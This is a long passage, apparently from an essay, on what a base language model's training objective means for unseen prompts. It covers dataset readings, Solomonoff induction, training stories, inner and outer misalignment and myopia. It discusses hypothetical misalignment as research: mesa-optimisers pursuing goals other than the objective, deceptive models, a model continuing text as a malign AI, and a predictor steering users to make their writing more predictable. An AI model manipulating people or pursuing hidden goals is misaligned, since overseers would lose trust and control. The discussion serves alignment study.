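The weight of θ in the average, relative to that of θ*, is proportional to exp(n × r). If r converges to a negative number as examples accumulate, the rival concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially. If r is −0.7, for instance, each example roughly halves that weight, and ten examples reduce it to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

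The difficulty is that the jumps between examples are improbable under θ* as well, and could be less improbable under a wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that θ* still wins if, for every rival,

Σ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε(start) + ε(delimiter)

The left side adds up, over the tokens of one example, how far the rival's predictions diverge from the ones that fit the prompt. The right side bounds the misleading evidence that can come from the delimiter and the unnatural start of each example. Longer examples increase the left side without changing the right, so they help, and both the inputs and the answers are informative. If the condition holds, then as n grows, the most probable answer under the pretraining distribution becomes the most probable answer to the task. Rivals too similar to θ* to rule out also give similar answers, and under further assumptions the remaining error falls roughly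 in inverse proportion to the length of an example.

This result supports the typical-text reading on an important point, that a prompt can be quite untypical of the web and still have a sensible best prediction. But it applies only to a model that fits the pretraining distribution perfectly, and only to the model's top answer, not its full set of probabilities. It also assumes that θ* is among the concepts behind the training data, and that every transition between states has a probability above zero under θ*, so it covers prompts that are improbable but not impossible.

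Xie and colleagues tested the theory on real networks with an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, drawn from five concepts. Networks trained on it learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more examples and longer ones. A small four-layer network failed to do so if its training data came from a single concept, or if the data contained every possible transition at random. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts absent from its training data. So in this setting, the networks could identify only concepts that had appeared in training.

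One result doesn't fit the idea that the pretraining distribution alone determines how a model answers unseen prompts. On the version with a vocabulary of 50, networks with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on fresh pretraining text, 1.33, but answered 81 and 85 percent of the prompts correctly. The margins of error for those two scores overlap. An LSTM had a slightly higher loss and got 96 percent right. The perfect predictor in the theory is a single function, but imperfect networks with nearly equal losses can answer unusual prompts differently.

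The division into separate concepts is partly a matter of convenience. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) adopts this setting, with a hidden Markov model for each task, and then merges these models into a single large one. The hidden state of the merged model also specifies which task a document belongs to.

### Which web, and at what date

"Typical internet text" could mean a page drawn at random from the web or a page that people are likely to read, and the two are very different. Neither describes the filtered and reweighted mixture that GPT-3 trained on, let alone Olmo 3's synthetic files.

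Under the camera account, we can repair this reading by treating the filter and the sampling weights as part of the camera. "Typical" then means typical of what the developer's procedure yields, whether or not that resembles the web. This seems to be the best version of the reading, but it gives up most of the difference from the looser form of the weighted-dataset reading. Somebody also still has to decide which parts of the procedure are fixed and which could have turned out otherwise. For example, the same training data could be a draw from crawls of 2016 to 2019, or from crawls made whenever a developer happens to train a model, and no document in the data decisively favours either description.

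The choice matters a great deal for prompt B. Suppose that if the collection period ran past 2050, 1 percent of journal papers would be dated 2050. In the invented example, a 1.7 percent chance of such a period would be enough to make a genuine paper from 2050 as probable as a piece of fiction. The training loss did not rule out such a period, although Kokotajlo's phrase "of 2019" does so by definition.

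Hubinger and colleagues treat the time of collection as a hidden variable that the model has to estimate. They point out that a model must have some uncertainty about when collection stopped, and that developers do sometimes train a model on 2021 data and then fine-tune it on 2022 data. But their best guess was that the models of the time didn't make real predictions about the future and mostly continued the prompt as if somebody had written it in an alternative present.

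Their evidence was weak, as they acknowledged. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even in text with a future date. When they asked text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model, whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted reports of midterm elections in years that had none, so its judgements may be weak evidence of how it handles dates.

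They suggest two ways to get predictions about the future. Developers could train on documents in date order, so that the model is always predicting text written after everything it has seen. Or they could label every document with its date and web address, then prompt the model with a label from the future. The second method is hard to reconcile with Bayesian inference over past text. If labels in the training data are sometimes wrong, the most likely explanation for a label dated 2050 may be that it is wrong. If they are never wrong, a process that ended in 2019 could not have produced that label.

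### When no source fits

In that last case P(x) is zero, so the reading gives no best prediction. Xie and colleagues exclude such prompts by assumption. Such prompts are probably rare on the real web, because people misquote, mistype and paste things in the wrong place, so almost any string could appear somewhere.

A more common problem is a prompt that almost certainly didn't come from any ordinary source. The best prediction then depends on which strange source is least improbable. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a present-day document that contains a full solution to AI safety. Since researchers are very unlikely to have produced one by now, a model might continue it as the work of a joker, or of a malign AI that has deceived everyone. The continuation could fit the typical-text reading exactly and still be useless or dangerous to the person who wrote the prompt.

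### Barnes's criticism and the replies

Beth Barnes, in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, doubts that calling a model a simulator adds much to saying that it predicts which token would come next in the training data. She had met people who imagined prompting an ideal model with the screen of a computer they wanted to break into, and reading the computer's secrets in the reply. She objects that there is no well-defined correct way to generalise to a prompt unless that exact sequence was in the training data. To the extent that one exists, she argues, it is to give what would have followed if the sequence had appeared in the data. For the report of a very expensive experiment that nobody has run, that would be made-up results rather than the results the experiment would give.

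The two points support different readings. The first is close to the view of the commenter on *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective* who defended the weighted dataset. The second is the typical-text reading, but the word "somehow" leaves out how to choose a population, which is the difficult part.

Barnes's best evidence for attending to the data is a model's response to missing text. The prompt introduces a blog post about language models but includes only its title, followed by a question about what the post says about the history of the field. The model describes the contents of the missing post. She thinks this happens partly because the training data include documents that lost some of their text, for instance because it was inside an image or because the developer's processing removed it. A simulated careful reader would notice the gap, but a model predicting text typical of its training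 data might not, because such gaps are common there. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* supports her view with a similar case, in which a model writes reviews of non-existent films in the voices of famously truthful characters, who ought to say that they have never heard of them.

Other critics object to "simulator" as an account of how a network works. Habryka, who says the core thesis is wrong (a remark recorded in *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*), points to documents that give a cryptographic hash and then the text it was computed from. The author had the text first, so stepping through events in the order they appear on the page would not help a model predict the text. This is a good argument against a step-by-step simulation inside the network. It does not bear on what the objective is, because the best prediction after the hash is still the text that produced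 it, even if no feasible computation could find it.

Greenblatt adds that good prediction doesn't guarantee good text. If a model is altered so that it always gives a probability of 1 percent to a new token that never occurs in the data, its loss rises by about 0.01 nats per token. By the time the altered model has generated 1,000 tokens, it has almost certainly produced the new one, and the text so far has zero probability under the training distribution. The model can then generate anything without affecting its loss.

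In the comments on the two posts, one person said he had always thought of a simulation as covering a distribution over worlds, which narrows as the prompt adds information. Greenblatt agreed that this was the correct interpretation of janus's essay and called his own point about the terminology narrow and pedantic. Another reply was that the text itself evolves, by rules the model supplies. Greenblatt answered that any random process fits this description if its state includes its entire history, so the description has little content. Commenters also defended the term "simulator" as useful because it had discouraged people from treating GPT-3 as an agent with goals of its own, and had kept the model distinct from the characters in its text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* uses "predictor" instead for reasons much like Greenblatt's, according to one of the researchers behind it.

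The two sides ended up disagreeing mostly about vocabulary. Barnes's first objection is the exception, because calling the model a predictor doesn't specify which text it is supposed to predict.

### The other two prompts

That objection hardly matters for prompt A, the plumber's sentence. The process could easily have produced the sentence, and its likely sources are all common. The probabilities for the next few words would be almost the same whether the crawl was from 2016 or 2019, and whether the filter was strict or lax. In every case, "he had fallen off it" is a far better continuation than a string of brackets. The typical-text reading therefore lets us say that a model which produced the brackets had done badly, as Kokotajlo wanted to be able to say.

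Prompt C, the twenty random tokens, also has a best continuation in principle. Suppose that one document in a trillion consists of tokens that a programmer drew uniformly at random from the vocabulary of 50,000, and that one in a hundred thousand is a corrupted file. The programmer's method produces any particular string of twenty tokens with a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. Corrupted files tend to repeat a limited set of symbols, so suppose their probability of producing this string is 10⁻¹¹⁰. The programmer's document is then a billion times as likely to be the source, even though such documents are ten million times rarer. The best prediction gives every token an equal chance, for an expected loss of 10.8 nats. But nobody could measure these rates, and a slightly different guess about what corrupted files look like would reverse the result.

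## Third answer: any text, wherever it comes from

The plain-prediction reading doesn't assume that the text comes from the web. The model's task is to predict the next token of any text, and it does well if it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. The text could be a private letter or a newspaper from a later decade. The cross-entropy loss fits this reading because calculating it requires only a prefix, a prediction and the token that followed. Under this reading, GPT-3's low perplexity on the Penn Treebank counts as a success.

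A single prediction gets a loss this way, but comparing two models requires an average over many texts, and "any text" doesn't specify how many of each kind to include. The phrase has to mean text that actually occurs, in the proportions in which models receive it. If it meant every possible string of tokens, counted equally, each token would follow any given prefix equally often. The best prediction would then always give all 50,000 tokens an equal chance, and knowing English wouldn't help.

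### Harder than being the author

The best-known argument in this spirit is about how hard prediction is. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He thinks the difficulty of this task goes beyond the level of the smartest person who wrote any of the text. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the two primes.

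The author of such a line might choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. The model gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict 89. Predicting 97 then takes only a division. Factoring is easy for small primes, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two random primes with 300 digits each. If the author picks such primes at random, a model that can't factor the product has an expected loss of about 684 nats on the first prime. A model that can factor it has a loss of only 0.69 nats, because it doesn't know which prime comes first. Being able to factor therefore lowers the loss, even though the author never had to factor anything.

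Yudkowsky gives several more cases of text that is harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and a news story may report something nobody could have foreseen. People spend days writing texts that a network has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token. Predicting a person's exact mistake takes knowledge that the person didn't need in order to make it. In the most extreme case, a person who is asked for random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Saying "mongo" takes no effort, but giving it a 20 percent chance beforehand would take an extraordinary mind.

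He concludes that the training task is harder than "being an actual human", and that it would therefore be surprising if models solved it by thinking the way humans do.

An earlier post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, uses chess instead. If the web contains games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, a model that plays at Stockfish's level can predict those games better than one that doesn't, even if a person typed the moves.

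In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, titotal objected that a model trained only on human games would learn to play chess like a human and would lose badly to Stockfish. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, pointed out that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records give the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could play better than any human when the prompt lists its side as the winner.

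### What a model will learn

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied the day after Yudkowsky published. He agreed that the task has no ceiling at human level, but argued that this "does not inform us about what GPT-x will learn". A real network has limited computation, which is best used where it lowers the loss most. Modelling somebody's mind closely enough to predict "mongo" would be a terrible use of it. Kulveit compared this to people trying to predict lottery numbers. The task is impossible for them, and we can infer little about their abilities from the fact that they try.

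He also rejected the comparison between predicting text and being human. Human brains predict what their senses will register, and without limits on resources that task is as general as predicting text. A friend of his worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which meant predicting the combined results of a huge number of particle collisions. In his view, a model differs from a person in the data it has to predict, its architecture and its resource limits. These differences could make a network think less like a human or more like one. For example, the easiest way to predict a systematic human error may be to copy the process that produces it.

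Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that GPT is best thought of as a predictor and would become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he doubted that the difficulty of the task means much for models far from that limit. He imagined a rock-paper-scissors game in which each player sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a program can win a third of its games without doing anything difficult.

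Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking while working out what a human would say, or by producing the reasoning a human would write. One test is to ask the model for the outcome of a news story directly, then ask it to predict the reasoning of a person working out the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He thought each method was better in some ways, and that the loss function alone doesn't determine which will matter more.

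The list of primes shows that the prediction task has no ceiling at human level. Whether trained models will exceed that level is a separate question, which needs evidence about networks and training. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* distinguishes the two, and explicitly doesn't claim that a model can learn superhuman chess, because the model's architecture may not allow it. A comment there gives a little evidence that a model trained on prediction can outperform the people it learned from. The Maia chess programs learned from human games at fixed ratings, and to the commenter's knowledge at least the weaker ones play much better than the players in those games. A likely reason is that players make different random errors, so the most common move in a position is often better than a typical player's choice. This makes a model better than the average person it learned from, but not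 necessarily better than the best one.

Readers still disagreed about *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* when LessWrong users later reviewed it. Critics said its title and ending claim more than its argument supports. Defenders read it as a reply to people who think training on human text can't reward more than human ability, and it seems right on that narrower point. One reviewer added that the question had become academic by 2024, because developers were also using synthetic data and other kinds of training. The abilities of a finished system therefore don't show what text prediction alone would have taught it.

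None of this favours plain prediction over the typical-text reading. Lists of primes can appear on the web, so on either reading the best prediction after a product is its factors. The two readings give different predictions for text that a web crawl of 2019 could not have collected.

### The paper dated 2050 as a real paper

Prompt B, the heading of a mathematics paper dated 2050, could turn out to be such a text. Suppose a mathematician in 2050 runs an old base model, trained on data from 2019, over a newly submitted journal paper with that heading and records the loss at each token. A model that treats the heading as fiction might give the first word of the real abstract a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6 nats, while one that treats it as part of a journal paper might give that word 0.2, for a loss of 1.6 nats.

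The model that expected a journal paper did better on the plain-prediction reading. On the typical-text reading, with the population fixed at 2019, the model that expected fiction was right, because in the earlier invented example nearly all the documents with that heading were fiction. The paper on the mathematician's desk isn't part of that population. A model would have to predict the mathematics of 2050 to keep its loss low through the rest of the paper, which the typical-text reading never requires.

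A plain predictor should therefore use the prompt as evidence about the situation in which it is running, including the possibility that training is over and a user has typed or pasted the text. The date 2050 makes it more likely that the text comes from a user in 2050. A heading with nothing above it suggests that someone is trying out the model. That person may follow the heading with a remark about the model's output, in which case the model should have predicted that remark.

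A base model receives only the tokens, so it has to give the same probabilities after the same heading, whether the heading opens a short story from 2019 or a real paper from 2050. Its best prediction is an average over these cases, weighted by how often each occurs. If users paste in a real paper three times for every time the heading occurs in fiction, the model should give the real paper a 75 percent chance. But a developer in 2019 can't know that ratio, and the training loss doesn't depend on it. The standard is well defined once the texts exist, but training can't apply it in advance.

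### When the model writes the next token itself

When people use a base model to generate text, every token after the user's heading is drawn from the model's own predictions.

If we say that no real text follows, there is no loss, and performance on the prompt is as undefined as it was under the weighted-dataset reading. If we count the drawn token as what really came next, the expected loss at that position is

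−Σ q(z | x) log q(z | x)

which is the entropy of the model's own prediction. It doesn't depend on anything outside the model, and it is zero whenever the model gives one token a probability of 1, whichever token that is. A model that continues the plumber's sentence with "b" every time gets a perfect score. One that spreads its probability over several sensible words does worse. So the plain-prediction reading, which seemed to cover every prompt, gives either no verdict or a useless one on the most common use of a base model, and Kokotajlo had asked his question in order to describe failures in use.

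We could instead ask what would have followed if the user had kept typing. The answer depends on which user and which document we imagine, which is also the problem with the counterfactual training signal in *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective*.

If the user reads the output and types a reply, the reply is real text and the model's loss on it is defined. But the model has influenced the text it has to predict. That can't happen in pretraining on a fixed dataset, where the next token is the same whatever the model predicts. In a conversation, a leading question could make the user's next message easier to predict. People also post model output on the web, where a later crawl may collect it as training data. Under a literal plain-prediction reading, a model would be better if it made people's writing more predictable. Few people would call that good prediction, and pretraining on fixed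 data doesn't select for it.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

One formal theory does assign probabilities after every prompt, including those that no ordinary source would produce. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in the 1960s. Write the text in bits (16 per token are enough for a vocabulary of 50,000) and choose a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), the probability that a text begins with x is

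M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. This is roughly the chance that U will print x if coin tosses determine its program. Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution, so short programs count for most. The probability that x continues with z is M(xz) / M(x). This never requires dividing by zero, because for any x there is a program that simply contains x and prints it.

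Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, use a closely related form, which averages over sources as the typical-text reading does. The sources are now all the processes that a computer can simulate with the help of random bits. A source s gets a weight proportional to 2^(−K(s)), where K(s) is the length of the shortest program for it. Write ξ for the average, μ for the true source and w for the weight of μ. Since μ is one of the sources in the average,

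ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x)

for every text x. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this property dominance, and the theory's main guarantee follows from it. Dividing by ξ(x) and w and taking logarithms shows that log [μ(x) / ξ(x)] is never more than log (1/w). The average of the left side over texts from μ is the KL divergence between μ and ξ, which is a sum of the divergences at each token. The squared error at a token is never more than the KL divergence there, so

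Σ E[ Σ (μ(a | xₜ) − ξ(a | xₜ))² ] ≤ ln (1/w) ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

Here the outer sum runs over all positions t, the inner sum runs over all possible next symbols a, and xₜ is the text before position t. If the shortest program for the true source is 1,000 bits long, the total squared error is at most 693, however long the text, so the average over the first million positions is less than 0.0007. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls an early version of this bound the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

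The guarantee is much weaker for a single strange prompt. It covers the expected total error over texts drawn from μ, so, as *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes, later errors are small only after "most" beginnings.

### The choice of computer

The predictions also depend on U. Any universal computer can run another's programs with the help of a translation program, so switching computers changes program lengths by at most a constant. That constant can still determine the prediction after a short text. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, for any short text and any continuation, some universal computer predicts that continuation. The choice of computer matters less as the text gets longer, or if prior knowledge comes before it.

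Prior knowledge doesn't always remove the effect. For example, the predictor could read the whole web first and still not encounter prompt C, the string of twenty random tokens. Given any universal computer U, we can design a second one, V, that treats programs differently depending on how they begin. If a program begins with a 0, V runs the rest as U would, except that it prints "carburettor" after the first occurrence of C. If a program begins with ten 1s, V runs the rest exactly as U would. Programs with any other beginning print nothing.

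V is still universal, because it can run any of U's programs with ten extra bits. Every program for U now has an altered and an unaltered version, and the two fit the web equally well because C doesn't appear in it. But the altered version is nine bits shorter, so it gets 512 times the weight. After the web and then C, V gives "carburettor" a probability of at least 99.8 percent. Its guarantee is almost as good as U's, since ten extra bits add only 6.9 to the bound on the total error.

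The definition of a universal predictor allows V, though nobody would choose it for serious work. The choice of computer plays the same role as inductive bias in a network.

No program can compute Solomonoff's predictor exactly, so real models can at best approximate it. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) suggests that in-context learning could be a sign that language models roughly do so. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view, as its title indicates. Even a model with nearly the same average loss as Solomonoff's predictor could make very different predictions on unusual prompts.

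Li and Teng show why with texts made of 0s and 1s. Suppose the ideal predictor gives a prefix a probability of one in a million, and we replace its next 10,000 predictions after that prefix with a 50% chance for each digit. The expected loss over the whole text rises by at most 0.01 bits, because the prefix rarely comes up. But for a source that always starts with that prefix and follows a fixed sequence, all 10,000 predictions are now useless. The extra error is small when averaged over sources by their weights, but for one source with weight w, it can be of the order of the extra loss divided by w.

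### Prompts A and C

For prompt A, the plumber's sentence, the choice of occasion or reference computer hardly matters, unless somebody has designed the computer around that sentence. The web contains plenty of evidence about how such sentences continue. If a novelist types the words into a writing program, "he had fallen off it" is a good prediction whether she or the model finishes the sentence. The prediction has a loss only if she finishes it herself, and her next words determine that loss.

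For prompt C, a plain predictor's best prediction depends on where the twenty random tokens came from. On the web, the most likely source might be a corrupted file, but when the model is in use, it could well be a researcher's test script. If the script keeps drawing tokens at random, the best prediction again gives every token an equal chance. If it stops after twenty and records what the model writes, no prediction is better than any other.

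## The reply that this is the wrong question

All three readings leave some prompts without a verdict, or make the verdict depend on a choice the training data can't settle. Evan Hubinger, first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, thought Kokotajlo shouldn't choose among them. In *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective*, he asked instead for GPT-3's "training story", an account of what model people want training to produce and why it would.

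### What a training story contains

Hubinger had described the method in the post *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* Two later posts, *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories for SERI* and *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories*, apply it to actual proposals.

A story has two halves, a training goal and a training rationale. The training goal describes the model that developers want, ideally including the kind of algorithm it runs, and explains why it would be good to have. The training rationale explains why training would produce that model. It lists constraints, which are properties that any model produced by the training must have. Many different models can meet the constraints, so it also lists "nudges", which are reasons to expect the wanted model rather than the others. Critics can then ask whether each half is safe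 and whether it is competitive with other ways of building AI.

For a base model, the main constraint is a low loss on the training data, and the nudges have to come from inductive bias. The training story doesn't depend on how the base objective is worded beyond the training data. People's hopes for how the model will respond to a new prompt belong in the training goal, and they don't have to derive those hopes from the loss.

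Kokotajlo pointed out that GPT-3 was trained by supervised learning, a standard method, and asked which kinds of training the older vocabulary could handle. Hubinger answered that the vocabulary's usefulness depends on what developers want from the model, not on the kind of training. Terms like "base objective" work well when developers want a model that optimises for a specified objective. But people who are optimistic about language models usually hope that the models will generalise in some better way than learning to minimise cross-entropy, so a warning that a model might not learn to minimise it is true but doesn't help them.

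The invented example about Australia's capital shows why someone might not want to minimise the loss. On forum text, the best prediction gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.70. A user who wants the right answer would prefer a model that gives it a probability of 1, although that model's expected loss on the forum is infinite.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects more broadly to aiming for a model that pursues its training objective. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises the plan he criticises in three steps: write a loss function that captures what people want, train on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argues that every step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Pretraining doesn't include the first step, since cross-entropy on web text measures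 how well a model predicts the text, not what people want.

### Kokotajlo's rejoinder

Kokotajlo liked some things about training stories, but he thought it would be a pity to abandon terms that people in AI safety already used. He proposed that researchers keep the terms and admit that the base objective is a bit ambiguous, so it is sometimes unclear whether a mesa-optimiser is aligned with it. They would then give a few reasonable interpretations of the base objective, such as the wordings in his question, and present the classic arguments as reasons to expect models that are misaligned with every interpretation.

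Kokotajlo also thought the ambiguity could help the case for taking the problem seriously. If someone says that you get what you train for, so a language model will try to maximise predictive accuracy, he would ask whether they mean accuracy in general or accuracy on dataset D. He would then suggest that, whichever they pick, the model could plausibly end up pursuing the other one.

This is a good reply to someone who is sure what a model will pursue, because the different ways of stating the objective fit the training data equally well. It doesn't show that the difference between them would do any harm, and for the plumber's sentence (prompt A) there is hardly any difference.

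The test that counts a response as a failure only if it fails under every construal also needs changing, because no response to an unseen prompt can fail under the strict dataset wordings. The test works if we drop those wordings or use the looser version based on a fresh crawl, but it then identifies only uncontroversial failures. A model that continues the plumber's sentence with brackets fails under every construal, but a model that continues the mathematics paper dated 2050 (prompt B) as fiction passes under the typical-text reading, even if the paper turns out to be real.

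Hubinger said he didn't want to abandon the old terms either. He still thought the idea of unintended mesa-optimisation applied to GPT-3. He meant training stories as a general framework in which inner alignment is one specific thing that can go wrong.

Kokotajlo also worried that people would use the vagueness of training stories to talk themselves into "happy fairy tales". With the old terms, anyone building a very powerful AI has to admit that the objective they programmed differs from human values, because a philosopher can easily find the differences. With training stories, he expected to hear more sophisticated versions of "It just does what I meant it to do". Someone in the thread replied that alignment researchers have to guard against this all the time anyway, and that calling the explanations "stories" makes the danger obvious. Hubinger defended the method because it makes people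 say what sort of model they want and then consider how likely they are to get it rather than, say, a deceptive one. Kokotajlo still suspected that the stories would make wishful thinking worse, but he had little experience to base this on and was willing to try them.

The method exposed wishful thinking in the two posts that apply it. OpenAI had proposed to train a language model as a research assistant that would help with alignment and have no goals of its own. *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* found that the plan described how the assistant should behave but not what algorithm would make it behave that way, and that the nudges were weak. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories for SERI* found a similar gap in a proposal to make AI cooperative by training it in cooperative environments. In both cases, though, an outsider was examining the plan, whereas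 Kokotajlo was worried about the stories developers would tell about their own plans.

### Selected for prediction, or trying to predict

The two men were arguing partly about how much a training criterion tells us about the model it selects. In 2026 the writer Scott Alexander took up this question in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a reply to people who say that chatbots merely predict the next token. He points out that evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. A monk can even take a vow of celibacy, though his brain evolved to promote reproduction.

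Alexander adds a second level to the comparison. The genome couldn't hold everything useful, so evolution produced brains that learn, largely by predicting what the senses will register next. AI companies similarly gave their models a learning algorithm instead of a giant table of facts. He argues that in both cases the learning algorithm builds structures whose inner workings don't look like prediction. One of his examples is a study of how Anthropic's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents quantities such as the current line's character count as positions on helices in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helices. This process doesn't resemble looking up how often a line break follows a particular token.

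The example shows that a simple training criterion can produce a complicated mechanism, but not that the mechanism has a different aim, because its output is still an accurate prediction of the next token. The monk is a better example of pursuing something other than what selection favoured. But evolution's criterion still applies to him, and he does badly by it because he leaves no children, whereas cross-entropy can't be used to score a base model on a prompt that has no next token.

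AI safety researchers often divide failures along this line into "outer" ones, where the training objective doesn't capture what people wanted, and "inner" ones, where the model pursues something other than the training objective. In *Pop quiz*, Rohin Shah argues that sorting failures this way is misguided. He reports giving two scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Most of them called the first an outer failure, and almost all called the second an inner failure. But the second scenario was the first with more information added, so if the second is clearly an inner failure, the first can only be inner or ambiguous. The group was small, but even a few experts contradicting themselves is a bad sign for a distinction they use at work.

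*Outer vs inner misalignment* tries to preserve the distinction by defining it in terms of causes. A model is no longer being trained when it misbehaves in a test, so its behaviour can't depend on how anyone would score the test. It depends on the signals the model received in training and how it generalised from them. The post therefore calls a failure "outer" if wrong training signals are the main cause and "inner" if inductive bias is.

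Applied to base models, this approach doesn't need a loss on unseen prompts. A model that outputs "Sydney" because many forum posts in its training data say so has an outer failure, and one that continues the plumber's sentence with brackets has an inner one. Many cases would be harder to classify, because every response to an unseen prompt depends on both the data and the inductive bias. Someone would have to decide how many wrong forum posts make a failure outer.

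### Whether a model favours later tokens

A narrower argument concerns the word "next". Training scores each token separately, but janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, argues that it still pushes a model to give up some accuracy on the next token in order to predict later ones better. On janus's account, training doesn't push the model to choose tokens that would make the following text easier to predict.

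The first claim follows from how transformers work, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models. A transformer computes a set of internal numbers at each position in the text, and a mechanism called attention lets later positions read the numbers computed at earlier ones. Training lowers the loss at all positions together. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make the consequence visible by treating the weights used at each position i as a separate copy, θᵢ. If Lⱼ is the loss at position j, the gradient, which tells training how to change the weights, is

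Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂Lⱼ/∂θᵢ, with j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve the prediction made at position i. The terms with j > i change the computation at position i so that it helps with later predictions. In a real transformer, all the copies are the same weights, so every update mixes both kinds of term.

In a comment on janus's post, Caspar Oesterheld explains both claims with a toy model that reads x and predicts z₁, then predicts z₂ from x and the true z₁. One component, f, interprets x for both predictions. If f is too small to serve both perfectly, training will produce a compromise, which may make the prediction of z₁ less accurate. When asked, Oesterheld said he thought this would not happen in a model with unlimited capacity. Such a model could make every prediction as good as possible without making another worse.

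We can check the second claim with invented numbers. Suppose z₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After a 0, z₂ is always the same token, and after a 1 it is equally likely to be any of eight tokens. A model could give 0 a probability of 0.9 in an attempt to make z₂ easier to predict.

| Probability given to z₁ = 0 | Loss on z₁ | Loss on z₂ in training | Loss on z₂ if the model writes z₁ itself |
|---|---|---|---|
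| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.21 |

Favouring 0 would help the model only in the last column. In training, the model's predictions don't change the text, so favouring 0 would reduce its accuracy on z₁ without any benefit. As janus notes, this argument is weaker when the training data include text that language models wrote or influenced.

Wu and colleagues tested the first claim by blocking the gradients from later positions, which they call myopic training. They used an artificial task where the model must occasionally add up sin(10x) for each of the previous ten inputs x. Small transformers with normal training computed each sine as soon as the input arrived, even in a version where any given sine had a 90 percent chance of never being needed. In that version their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

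Ordinary language seems to require less of this. Wu and colleagues found that myopic training reduced performance only slightly in models the size of GPT-2, but more in a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters. They suggest that in small models, the features that help predict the next token mostly happen to help with later ones too. janus reports the same trend from informal experiments on models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures and warns against treating the experiments as strong evidence.

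Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that myopic training raised the loss on simple children's stories from 2.53 to 3.29, even in tiny models. This large increase is hard to reconcile with the small one at GPT-2 size, though the models and texts were different. Features such as parts of speech developed just as well without gradients from later tokens, so the extra loss didn't come from basic grammar.

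A model might also compute things that don't help with the next token because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A computation that is useful in one place therefore also runs in places where it isn't. Researchers measured what had taught a model trained on the board game Othello to keep track of squares that didn't affect the next legal move. They found that later predictions and the shared weights had both contributed, but detected no influence from the immediate prediction. A computation that seems useless for the next token is therefore weak evidence that the model is preparing for later ones.

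Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map to predict tokens several places ahead from the internal activations of Gemma 2, a Google language model. The map relied more on features that mainly affected the next prediction than on features that mainly affected later ones. So a researcher can read upcoming tokens out of a network even when the network has computed nothing specifically to predict them. In *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, Raghunathan reports that next-token training fails to produce planning on some minimal tasks that need it, while training on several tokens at once succeeds. A gradient from later tokens evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to plan.

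None of these experiments shows a model distorting its predictions to make later text easier to predict. *Steering behaviour testing for non-myopia in language models* tests for this directly and reports a model that was less likely to say "A" only when saying "A" made it more likely to have to swear later. The paper's preferred explanation is that the model gave up accuracy on one token for a better overall loss. If the prompt describes an inoffensive assistant, there is a simpler explanation. Such an assistant would avoid openings that lead to swearing, so a model optimising only next-token accuracy would also make "A" unlikely.

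### The question comes back inside the training goal

A training story for a base model has to specify what the desired model does with unseen prompts. Hubinger and colleagues show how hard this is in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, where they list nine things a language model might be internally. They discard four, including a loose collection of heuristics, because they don't expect those to reach human-level ability. Their analysis is therefore about models more capable than GPT-3, which could well have been one of the four. The other five differ in what they track when predicting.

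| What the model might be | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| An agent minimising its cross-entropy loss | What the training set contains, supposing that it is in training |
| An agent maximising long-run accuracy | Prompts over a long period and their correct continuations |
| A predictor with fixed "cameras" | For example, whatever appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022 |
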